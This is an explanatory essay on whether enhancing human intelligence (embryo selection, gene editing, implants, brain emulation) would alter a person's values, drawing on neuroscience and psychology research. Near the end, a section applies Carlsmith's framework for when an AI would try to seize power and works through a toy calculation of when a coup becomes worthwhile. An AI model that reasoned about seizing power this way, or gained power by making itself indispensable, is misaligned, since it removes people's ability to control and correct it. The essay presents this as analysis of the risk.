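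The average rating was 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 meant completely the same person. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so severity doesn't explain the difference. When Strohminger and Nichols allowed for all the symptoms at once, moral change was by far the best predictor of seeming different, with a standardised effect of 0.73, compared with 0.15 for loss of language. Memory loss and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

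The families came from online support groups and had to recall what the patient had been like, often years earlier. They were also describing lost ability, and nobody has done the same survey with people whose ability rose. If the result holds for gains in ability, Maria's friends would still feel they knew her after she became much more intelligent, and would begin to see a stranger only if she became less honest or less kind. They would at least be sensitive to the changes that matter most. But these patients lived with their families and mostly couldn't hide their changes, whereas an upgraded Maria could probably keep up a kind manner for as long as she liked.

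### Moral judgement after brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead near the midline, helps bring emotion into decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage there on both sides of the brain. In one, a baby starts to cry among villagers hiding from enemy soldiers, who will kill everyone if they hear it, and the patients had to say whether it is acceptable to smother the baby. They said yes to dilemmas of this kind more often than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain. They answered normally when the harm was less direct, or when the benefit was too small to make the choice difficult.

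Later research has found much the same pattern. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* also reports that such patients reach these decisions faster and sweat less while making them. They also tend to judge actions by their results and ignore the person's intentions. Someone who judged like this might forgive a nurse who tried to poison a patient and failed, but condemn one who gave the wrong drug by mistake.

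Damage to another region has the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people who had lost part of both hippocampi, which are essential for memory. They were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and the dilemmas aroused them more strongly. So if an upgrade changed the balance between these regions, Maria's moral judgements could move in either direction, even though nobody had intended to change them.

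The ventromedial patients still seem to have had feelings that influenced their choices. In another experiment Koenigs published in 2007, with Daniel Tranel, such patients were unusually likely to reject an unfair share of some money, although refusing meant that they got nothing. People with frontotemporal dementia also tend to accept the sacrifice, and *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, attributes this to reduced empathy and emotional engagement. For *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed a small group of patients about their reasons. Their answers suggested that they often felt positive about the choice and meant it as kindness. Two people can give the same answer from very different motives, so if Maria's answers changed, her friends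 could not tell from the answers alone which motive had changed.

They may not learn much about her conduct from the answers either. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told students that a machine was about to shock five mice, and that they could press a button to redirect the shock to a single mouse. The students believed this, though no mouse was shocked. Their earlier answers to written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

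### Smart drugs in healthy people

All of these patients were ill or injured. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) studied something closer to enhancement, using three drugs that students and office workers take in the hope of thinking better. On four days at least a week apart, 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

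The volunteers then had to fill a bag that had a weight limit, choosing items so that the contents were worth as much as possible. This is hard because the obvious method, starting with the item worth the most per kilogram, can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and there is one item worth £10 that weighs 6 kilograms and two that are each worth £7 and weigh 5 kilograms. If you start with the £10 item, nothing else fits and the bag is worth £10. Taking the other two instead makes £14. With more items, only a systematic search is likely to find the best combination.

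People tried harder on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking a placebo. They made about seven more moves per problem on dexamphetamine and about six more on methylphenidate. Yet they found the best answer no more often, about half the time, and their bags were worth slightly less on average. Each move added less value, apparently because they searched more randomly. People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

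So pills that people take to think better made them more willing to work but less efficient at it. If Maria's friends had seen her staying late over a problem, they might have concluded that her memory drug was helping. The experiment is a limited guide to her case because it used single doses and one kind of puzzle, and it measured effort rather than what people cared about. But it shows that drugs sold as aids to thinking can act on motivation first.

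### What very able people want

If intelligence itself changed people's motives, very intelligent people should want noticeably different things from everyone else. Psychologists have looked for such differences mostly by comparing IQ with personality. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined data from 162,636 people. Intelligence correlated most strongly with openness, a taste for new ideas and experiences, at 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The next strongest correlation was with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, at −0.09, meaning that more intelligent people tended to be very slightly less neurotic. Agreeableness, the broad trait closest to kindness, had almost no correlation with intelligence.

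Broad traits can hide narrower ones that correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. Anglim's team found that more intelligent people were somewhat less sociable and less orderly, and in 2023 Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones reported that several narrow traits were considerably linked to particular abilities. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or a willingness to manipulate people.

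In 2018 the economist Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, generosity, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. People who thought they were good at maths scored somewhat higher on all of these, which is mildly encouraging about generosity but less so about punishment. However, the survey measured ability by asking people how good they were at maths, and people who are confident about their maths may also be confident about their generosity.

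Behaviour can also change with intelligence even when motives stay the same. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported in 2019 that groups of more intelligent people learned to cooperate much more in a game played repeatedly with the same partner. The difference was greatest when cheating brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later. This suggests that the more intelligent players were better at seeing where their interests lay, although someone who watched only their behaviour might have thought they were nicer.

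The best evidence about exceptional people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell described 1,650 members who had been in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning at 13. Forty years later, many had remarkable careers. About 4 percent had tenure at a major research university, and together they held 681 patents. But their priorities were familiar, and both men and women tended to put family ahead of work.

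An earlier study from the same project directly measured the values of 203 gifted people. At 13 and again at 33, they filled in a questionnaire that ranked their interest in matters such as truth, money, power, beauty, helping others and religion. The typical person's two profiles had a correlation of 0.57, so their values were fairly stable but changed a good deal as they grew up, as most people's do. The participants also differed from one another in their values, so great ability hadn't pushed them all towards the same goals. Those differences helped to predict who would go into science and who into law or writing.

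Genes associated with success at school affect much more than intelligence. In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues took genetic data on how long more than a million people had stayed in education, and statistically removed the part that also predicted scores on cognitive tests. The remainder accounted for 57 percent of the genetic influence on education. The genetic variants behind it tended to go with particular personality traits, less risky behaviour and a higher risk of some psychiatric disorders. Because the method makes this remainder independent of test scores, it can't show how independent motivation and intelligence are.

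### From the normal range to seven standard deviations

The enhancement plans described earlier aim for seven standard deviations above the average. We can work out what the population studies would predict for somebody at that level. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, the expected change in one is its correlation with the other, multiplied by the change in the other:

expected change in openness = 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 standard deviations

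This would take an average person to about the 92nd percentile. They would be strikingly open to new ideas, but about one person in twelve already is. For a trait whose correlation with intelligence is 0.03, the change would be only about 0.2 standard deviations, which friends might not notice. The calculation would be a strong reason to expect a recognisably human Maria if it were sound, but it assumes that intelligence causes the change in personality and that the relationship is a straight line, and neither assumption is safe.

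Openness could easily raise test scores instead, since curious people read more and so learn more words. Anglim's team did find that openness was more closely linked to acquired knowledge than to solving unfamiliar problems. Or something else may raise both openness and intelligence. Markus Jokela and colleagues reported in 2017 that Finnish conscripts born in 1976 scored between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations higher on several personality traits, such as self-confidence and sociability, than those born in 1962. Intelligence test scores had been rising too, but better schools, smaller families or greater wealth might explain both trends. If intelligence doesn't cause openness, an upgrade that raised only intelligence would not change openness.

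The error could also go in the other direction, because the correlation comes from people whose abilities and feelings developed together from birth in an unmodified brain. The Parkinson's drugs and Mr B.'s electrodes changed what people wanted without making them any cleverer, and an upgrade could do the same, in addition to any effect of the added intelligence.

The assumption of a straight line is just as doubtful. If the true relationship bends slightly, the change in a trait might be 0.2*x* plus or minus 0.03*x*², where *x* is the rise in intelligence in standard deviations. The 0.03 is invented, but it illustrates how a slight bend could make a straight-line prediction wrong for large rises in intelligence.

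| Rise in intelligence | Change if the line is straight | If it bends upwards | If it bends downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.40 | 2.87 | −0.07 |

At two standard deviations, each bent version is only 0.12 standard deviations from the straight line, which many studies would miss. At seven standard deviations, the trait might have risen to a level found in about one person in 500, or not risen at all. A sudden threshold would be even harder to foresee. A mind might stay attached to its friends until it could no longer have a satisfying conversation with them, and nobody has been able to find out where that point is.

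More data on gifted people would help only up to a point. The most extreme group followed by the project for mathematically gifted children was about one in 10,000, or roughly 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If intelligence follows a bell curve, only about eight people alive are more than six standard deviations above it. Even the idea of seven is uncertain, because an IQ score describes how a person ranks among other people. Where there is nobody to rank against, it is unclear what a straight-line extrapolation would measure.

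Maria's upgrades would both alter her brain and raise her intelligence, which these studies examine separately. The studies of patients show that altering a circuit can change what a person wants, sometimes within months and unintentionally. The studies of able people show that motives vary little with intelligence within the normal range in ordinary brains. They would be a reasonable guide if an upgrade made her only a little cleverer and barely touched the circuits behind her motives. If an upgrade rebuilt much of her brain, neither set of studies would show whether she would still care about her patients, or even which outcome was more likely.

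## Which methods of enhancement put motives most at risk?

How much of Maria's brain an upgrade would rebuild depends mainly on the method. TsviBT, whose plan aims for seven standard deviations above the mean, is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes him as a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the main methods. It begins with a table of scores that he admits he made up, so his reasons are more useful than his numbers. He expects much more value drift from brain emulation than from any other method, because engineers would have to get a whole mind working from nothing, while the other methods start with a normal human brain and change it.

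| Method | What it does to the machinery of motivation | Progress so far | Can anyone undo it? | Who chooses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an embryo | Picks one of the brains the parents might have produced anyway | On sale | No | The parents |
| Editing an embryo | Grows a new brain from an unusual combination of genes | A few children, each with one gene targeted | No, and descendants may inherit it | The parents |
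| Editing an adult's genes | Alters cells in a brain that has finished developing | Experiments on mice with rare diseases | Only by editing again | The adult |
| Brain implant | Sends signals into or between existing circuits | Trials for people with paralysis | Doctors can switch it off, but the brain may have adapted to it | The adult |
| Brain-to-brain link | Lets one person's brain activity affect another's | Very simple messages | As for an implant | Both adults |
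| Added neural tissue | Adds cells that join existing circuits | Small transplants for Parkinson's disease | Hardly | The adult |
| Brain emulation | Rebuilds everything in software | Partial models of flies | Engineers can restore a backup, but scanning destroys the original brain | The adult |

### Choosing and editing embryos

Choosing an embryo is the mildest method. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each IVF embryo. A company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also offers predictions about intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among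 ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest instead of picking at random would raise the child's predicted IQ by about half of it, or 7 points.

The true gain may be smaller. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that fertility doctors and geneticists are still urging parents to slow down. But even 7 points would hardly threaten a child's motives, since the same parents might have had the same child without a test.

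Parents may also start choosing motives directly. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 percent of people were willing to screen embryos for traits unrelated to health. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The study also covered antisocial behaviour. A score for that would reflect whatever the researchers measured, such as criminal records or questionnaire answers, and nobody could say which circuits would be altered by selecting for it.

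Benson-Tilsen wants a much larger change and thinks that altering the genes an embryo starts with is the method that will work. Scientists could edit stem cells, or they could make cells resembling eggs and sperm in a dish, keep those with the best scores, combine them and repeat. His estimate of the gain starts from existing scores, which capture a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. He rounds this down to a ninth. The square root of that share is the correlation between score and IQ, so a rise of 10 standard deviations in the score gives

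√(1/9) × 10 = 1/3 × 10 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations of IQ

or about 50 IQ points. That would take an average child to a level that about one person in 2,000 reaches naturally, less than halfway to his target of seven. To reach seven with the same amount of selection, he would need a correlation of 0.7, from a score that captured 49 percent of the variation.

The estimate assumes that the variants in the score actually cause higher intelligence, that their effects add up, and that the relationship stays linear out to ten standard deviations, which no human has reached. Geneticists have reason to doubt each assumption. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant can appear to raise a child's IQ when it actually affects how the parents behave. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared siblings, who share a home, and found that the apparent effects of genetic variants on cognitive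 ability shrank. Most scores are also based on data from people of European ancestry and predict less well for others. Benson-Tilsen says genes explain more than 70% of the differences in IQ. Twin studies of adults often give figures that high, but methods that measure DNA directly usually give much lower ones.

Selection this strong would also amplify side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that the score has a correlation of −0.05 with kindness. Nobody would notice this among ordinary people, but a rise of 10 standard deviations in the score would lower kindness by half a standard deviation. A child who would otherwise have been average would then be less kind than about 69 percent of people. Researchers could look for such correlations in living people and avoid the variants responsible, provided they could measure kindness well enough.

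No one is close to doing this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, but he had targeted only one gene, and Benson-Tilsen's plan would probably need hundreds of changes. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is epigenetic. An embryo develops properly only if its DNA carries the right chemical marks, which control what genes each cell uses, and scientists don't yet know how to give laboratory-made cells all the right marks.

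### A child who grows up with her values

Suppose Maria has a daughter, Ana, from an embryo edited in this way. Like every child, Ana acquires her first values with the brain she already has. She has no earlier self whose values hers could have drifted from, so nobody could use the tests that compare a person before and after a change. Editing embryos therefore looks safe from value drift partly by definition.

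Ana's parents need to know whether she would develop recognisably human values at all. There are good reasons to hope so, since she would have a stomach, hormones, the usual circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a childhood in which she depended on other people for years. Her abilities and feelings would develop together. The studies of gifted people are better evidence about Ana than about her mother, because those people, like Ana, were born with the brains that made them clever.

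But Ana lacks a protection that adults have. Maria can refuse an upgrade she expects to make her colder, as Gandhi refuses the pill. Nobody can ask Ana before she exists. If the edits weakened her capacity for pity, she wouldn't remember having felt more. Her friends would have known no earlier Ana, so they could compare her only with her classmates or siblings. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a baby can't consent. He replies that parents could also give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity. But they would need scores for sanity, which would be open to the same doubts as scores for IQ.

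Researchers could learn much more from a generation of such children than from Maria alone. If a thousand of them grew up and unusually many were callous, researchers would see the pattern, and parents could stop using those variants. But this would take about twenty years, and by then the thousand would be adults with as much right to their values as anyone else. Their upbringing might also affect them in ways no genetic study could predict. For example, a girl who is far cleverer than her parents at the age of six may learn different lessons about trusting people than they did.

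Ana could still face her mother's problem later. If she got an implant at forty, she would have values to lose, and her genes would have made her brain less like the brains doctors had tested it on.

### Changing a brain that has already grown

Adults could receive some of the same genetic variants. Engineers would send editing molecules into the brain, probably inside viruses or tiny fat particles. In 2025 Alexander Sousa, David Liu and colleagues used a related method to correct mutations in the brains of mice with a severe movement disorder. Raising intelligence would mean editing many genes in billions of cells. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, because the edits would miss many cells, some of the genes act only in childhood, and the periods when a young brain learns most easily would have passed.

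That is a smaller gain than he hopes for from embryos, but the risk to motives could be larger for each point gained. Geneticists know what a variant tends to do in people who have had it since conception, but not what it does to someone who receives it at forty. Editing might also reach some brain regions better than others. If it changed Maria's cortex but not her hypothalamus, it would create the kind of imbalance Yudkowsky feared. And the treatment would not wear off if her friends disliked the result.

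A brain implant that only reads signals cannot directly alter what someone wants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators have cleared Neuralink to start a later-stage trial of its implant. The device records brain signals through thin threads, and software turns them into commands that let people with paralysis use a computer. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far.

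An implant for better thinking would have to send signals back into the brain. Benson-Tilsen suggests connecting distant regions of one brain, because about half of the human brain consists of long-range wiring, compared with about a tenth in rodents. He thinks this would probably take more than a million connections, but today's implants have fewer than ten thousand. Existing electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, and that damage remains after the current is switched off.

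Even so, the off switch is valuable. When Mr B.'s batteries ran down, he went back to listening to the Rolling Stones. Maria's doctors could turn her implant off for a week each year and ask her what she thought of the decisions she had made with it on. She would remember making them, and she would judge them with a brain much closer to the one she had before the implant. This would work best early on, because after ten years her own circuits would have adapted to the implant, and she might be confused or ill without it.

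Linking two brains might also let one person's motives leak into the other's. In 2019 Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues let two people advise a third on whether to turn a block in a game like Tetris. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the senders' decisions, and magnetic pulses delivered each one to the receiver as a flash of light or no flash. A single yes or no is unlikely to carry anyone's desires. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who were born joined at the head with a bridge of tissue between their brains, are a more informative case. In 2011 the journalist Susan Dominus reported their family's belief that each could sense some of what the other sensed. Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana didn't, and Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. So two people may be able to share a sensation and still disagree about whether it is pleasant.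 But the twins had been linked since before birth, and two people first linked as adults might not keep their preferences as separate.

The remaining way to enlarge a living brain is to add cells. Benson-Tilsen imagines surgeons transplanting more than 100 million neurons, about 0.1 percent of the number Maria already has. He notes that their arrangement may matter, and that nobody can yet grow high-quality neurons outside the body. Transplanted neurons can play a part in motivated behaviour. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues put clumps of lab-grown human neurons into newborn rats, and later trained the rats to lick for water when light activated the human cells. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported transplanting dopamine neurons into 12 people with Parkinson's disease to help them move. Because dopamine drugs have led some patients to gamble compulsively, doctors have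 good reason to ask transplant patients about gambling too.

Adding neurons to the cortex can make an animal less social, even if no one alters the circuits that make company rewarding. In 2014, Wei-Qun Fang, Nancy Ip and colleagues gave unborn mice a drug that made them grow too many neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. As adults, the mice showed less interest in other mice and kept repeating the same actions. Because the extra neurons had been there since before birth, the result is more relevant to changes to embryos than to transplants.

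### Copying a brain into a computer

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the right outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on Maria's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

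By this definition, a faithful emulation would start with Maria's motives. Whatever in her brain turns the sight of a crying patient into a wish to help would work the same way in the copy. The engineers would not need to understand that mechanism, so they would avoid the problem of specifying her motives. This holds only if the emulation is faithful, and the newest work on flies shows how much that requires.

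In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe it in an earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which. It contains 166,691 neurons and took about 44 person-years to check, but only about 40 percent of the detected connections have both ends on checked neurons.

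Small differences in wiring can have large effects on motives. When Berg and colleagues compared a male fruit fly's brain with existing maps of female brains, cell types that differ between the sexes made up only 4.8 percent of the male's central brain. Some of these differences act as switches that send the same sensory signal into circuits for opposite behaviours. In mice, a virgin female will look after pups that a virgin male would kill, and this difference depends on one group of neurons in the amygdala. An emulation that is accurate almost everywhere could still have such a switch reversed.

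A connectome also leaves out a great deal. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or slow those connections are, or the neurons' electrical properties. After people online made copies of the fly's brain appear to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault described these omissions in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

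Wiring alone can still produce impressive behavior. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took a female fly's wiring map, gave every neuron the same standard settings and connected the network to a simulated body, without training it. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 percent of smell sources. When they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, it reached 18 percent.

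They also removed the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns which smells are good or bad. The fly still walked and avoided walls about as well as before, but it lost its attraction to the smell and never reached any of the three sources in a test. The team's program turned activity in the mushroom body's output neurons into a single number for how attractive the smell was. When the team set that number by hand, the damaged fly went to all three sources.

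Minnick and colleagues then tried to teach the fly to avoid a smell by weakening certain connections whenever a punishment signal arrived. The fly learned to turn away from the smell, but it did so even when the punishment came without the smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the relevant neurons respond to any one smell, but in the simulation about two-thirds of them fired whatever the smell was. After the team reduced one class of connection to 15 percent of its apparent strength, the fly learned to avoid the smell only when the punishment came with it.

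They knew which way to adjust the connection because other scientists had measured those neurons in living flies. Nobody has comparable measurements of the circuits behind human pity. Benson-Tilsen expects engineers to fill such gaps with whatever makes the emulation work. The structures beneath the cortex would probably have the most gaps, since he considers them harder to model. Engineers can easily test whether an emulated Maria can solve a diagnostic puzzle, but if she solves it, they may move on without noticing that a setting they guessed has changed how she feels about the patient.

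Training for whatever works can produce something far from the original. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes connecting a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network that learned to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. The worm has no legs, and its wiring evolved for wriggling, so the trained network must have supplied what the wiring lacked. If engineers trained part of an emulation to reproduce Maria's bedside manner, her friends might see a perfect likeness in an emulation that had kept very little of her.

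Better models of the body may help to prevent this. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a model that connects the fly's nerve cells to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of its bristles. When the researchers prompted the model to turn left or right, certain neurons showed patterns like those in living flies making the same movement. An emulated Maria would also need a body, or a good imitation of one. Her hunger depends on hormones from her stomach, so somebody would have to decide how much of each to send her.

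Simulating a human brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole brain, and that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which dopamine and similar substances change how whole circuits behave. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a digital twin of a primate's brain about ten years away.

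Computing power is no longer the main limit on emulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has, on a Chinese supercomputer. They based it on MRI scans, which show the large pathways between regions but not individual connections. The program generates the individual connections as it runs, and the network isn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

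If engineers eventually succeed, the emulated Maria will wake up caring about everything she cared about the day before, but her motives will be at risk whenever somebody edits her. An emulation is easier to change than a living brain because no skull limits its size and edits can't kill cells, and engineers would have many reasons to improve her. One contributor to the discussion of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that she keep an earlier version of herself with the power to undo each change, and a still older version to advise that one. The contributor thinks later versions must be able to revise these rules, or the rules will eventually become a stupid formality, but this would also let a Maria who had changed for the worse revise them.

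Speeding Maria up would leave each circuit as it was, but would separate her from the people her motives concern. Copying her would repeat any error in the scan. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, doubts that anyone can yet say whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. But he points out that if emulation works, scanning one brain and copying the result a thousand times will probably be much cheaper than scanning a thousand brains. The emulation would also need to be sped up only once. So a government that wanted a thousand brilliant advisers might run a thousand copies of Maria. If the scan had lost some of her pity, every copy would lack it, and they could not discover the loss by comparing themselves with one another.

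## Should enhanced humans be trusted to choose goals for everyone?

A government that ran a thousand copies of Maria would depend on her motives, even if it had only wanted her intelligence. Some people would take that risk deliberately by relying on augmentation, which means making a good person smarter, to produce a safe superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* (2014) which combination of methods for giving a powerful mind good motives suits the situation, rather than which method is best.

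The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) that we may have no choice about whether to use augmentation. It will be the only method available if enhancing brains turns out to be the only route to superintelligence, and it won't be available at all if AI gets there first. He also thinks the method has serious shortcomings. Augmenting Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but each upgrade could exaggerate the original person's flaws. Even a good person might reason her way to a terrible conclusion, such as that it would be morally best if humanity ceased to exist.

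Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend stopping AI development and using the time to enhance researchers, which would remove Yudkowsky's earlier objection to augmentation, that AI would probably come first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare people who think they can align a superintelligence to alchemists, who often felt sure that they knew how to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect a plan to work only when it would. These researchers could then work out how to build a superintelligence that shares human goals. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as the most promising of several options, but aren't sure that it would succeed.

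### Researcher, adviser or ruler

How much of Maria has to survive her upgrades depends on what other people let her do.

| Her role | Who has the last word | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | People who check her results | Enough honesty that she doesn't hide flaws in her work |
| Adviser on what people want | People who can refuse her advice | Honesty, and a sense of what matters to ordinary people |
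| Ruler | Maria | Nearly everything she cares about, including things nobody thought to list |

People don't need to trust a mathematician's motives to accept a proof, because they can check every line. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to work on the alignment problem because ordinary ones can't tell a real solution from a convincing mistake. But then ordinary researchers couldn't check Maria's solution either, so they would have to trust her motives. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same argument against letting AIs do the research. It is weaker against Maria because she began with human motives, but only if she still has them.

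Maria's research could also let her choose a machine's goal, even though nobody meant her to have that choice. Making a machine pursue a given goal is a technical problem, but deciding what the goal should be is not. A parliament could choose the goal and leave Maria the technical part, but it would then need somebody else who understood her design well enough to confirm that she had used that goal.

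As an adviser, Maria would need to care about reporting people's wishes fairly, even when she thought those wishes foolish. Suppose most people want to run their own hospitals, but she knows she could run them better. She might start to report what people would want if they were as clever as she is. They could refuse her advice, but only while they could manage without her. Once governments act on her advice because nobody else can understand the problems, she has much of a ruler's power, even though nobody decided to give it to her.

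Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI, between a system that follows instructions safely and a "sovereign", which people would trust to shape the whole future with nobody able to stop it. He thinks only the sovereign might need exactly the right values. He would rather nobody built one, partly because he doubts that even a perfectly benevolent dictator would be an ideal result.

He also gives four things that affect whether an AI tries to seize power: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how strongly it objects to the means, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants what power would bring. These apply to people too, and they imply that an upgrade could make Maria dangerous without changing her values. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks ruling would let her do 10 units more good than she could do legitimately. A failed attempt would cost 20 units, and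 she dislikes the idea of a coup enough to count it as a cost of 5. If *p* is her chance of success, she will try when

10p − 20(1 − p) > 5

which means when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. At forty, she has no chance, so the idea never occurs to her. After the upgrades, her chance might be 95 percent. Everyone who knew her at forty would have called her trustworthy, and her values would be the same, but part of what kept her harmless was that she couldn't have succeeded.

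Maria would be safer if she treated seizing power as forbidden, as an honest person treats lying, because her chance of success would then not affect her decision. Carlsmith hopes for AIs that treat seizing power this way, but he takes seriously the worry that a capable mind will find a way to get the same result without breaking any of its rules. Even if Maria would never stage a coup, she might gain the same power by making herself indispensable.

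### The case for cleverer people, and the case against

Benson-Tilsen, whose plan relies mainly on changing embryos, gives reasons for optimism that enhancement would make a catastrophe from AI less likely in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). He compares powerful technology to surgery, where anyone with a knife can cut into a patient but it takes a great deal of knowledge to help one. He therefore thinks extra intelligence should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. It should help most with problems that allow only one attempt, because people can't learn those by trial and error. He also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger of their work more vividly, as someone who understands viruses recoils from a used needle.

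Some critics say the world needs wisdom and better values more than cleverness. Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement is a difficult mental task, and that even values depend on understanding. This is partly right, since Maria couldn't help her patients much if she didn't understand their illnesses. But Ruth, who lost her compassion after a head injury, may understand her friends' distress perfectly well. He also questions the critics' sincerity, because anyone who believed society turns extra intelligence into harm ought to be working full time on fixing society. That doesn't follow, because people can be right about a problem they don't know how to solve.

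His case depends on wide access to the technology. If only a few people could use it, they might escape everyone else's control. He thinks wide access would make the majority better at restraining the few who behave badly.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists every reason he can think of on the other side, including some he doesn't believe. One is that societies have learned how to raise and restrain only the kinds of people they have had so far. With children far cleverer than any before, they would be worse at teaching them values, giving them friends and a place in the world, noticing when they were lying or mistaken, and punishing them. Another is that a very clever young person might look at how badly the world is run and feel entitled to shake it up.

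If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might make the same mistakes and stop correcting one another, while everybody else trusted them too much. People willing to go first might also be unusually reckless, and persecution could make them bitter. Enhancement might also speed up the wrong work. A lack of new ideas holds back some AI research, and clever people would supply them, but regulating AI depends more on slowly persuading voters and politicians, most of whom would be no cleverer than before.

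None of these dangers requires a damaged motivation system. Maria's daughter Ana could have a normal capacity for affection and still grow up lonely, contemptuous of her teachers and sure that she knows best. The two lists don't show which effect would be larger. Benson-Tilsen admits he can't predict it, but he still expects enhancement to help overall.

### Does good judgement grow with intelligence?

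Wei Dai, who raised the problem of ontological crises in humans, questions whether intelligence would help with the decisions that matter most. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he estimates that about 11 million people have a higher IQ than his, which he supposes is 145. He says that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not working to prevent a disaster from AI. He grants that they might not have thought about it ten years ago, but says they no longer have that excuse. Dai concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, depends surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, enhancement could give humanity harder strategic problems without making it better at solving them.

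The figure of 11 million is based on an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 everywhere. About 0.135 percent of people would then score above 145, which is three standard deviations above the average. Another reader pointed out that these numbers come from rich, healthy countries. Dai's revised estimates ranged from one million to 7.5 million, which would still be plenty for his argument.

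The reply he received called this a good question. It said that enhancement would probably still be very valuable, but that people should also learn to influence other traits, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and improve the intellectual culture in which enhanced children would grow up. This is a significant concession, because a plan that also requires better parenting and a better culture is much harder to carry out than one that requires only better genes.

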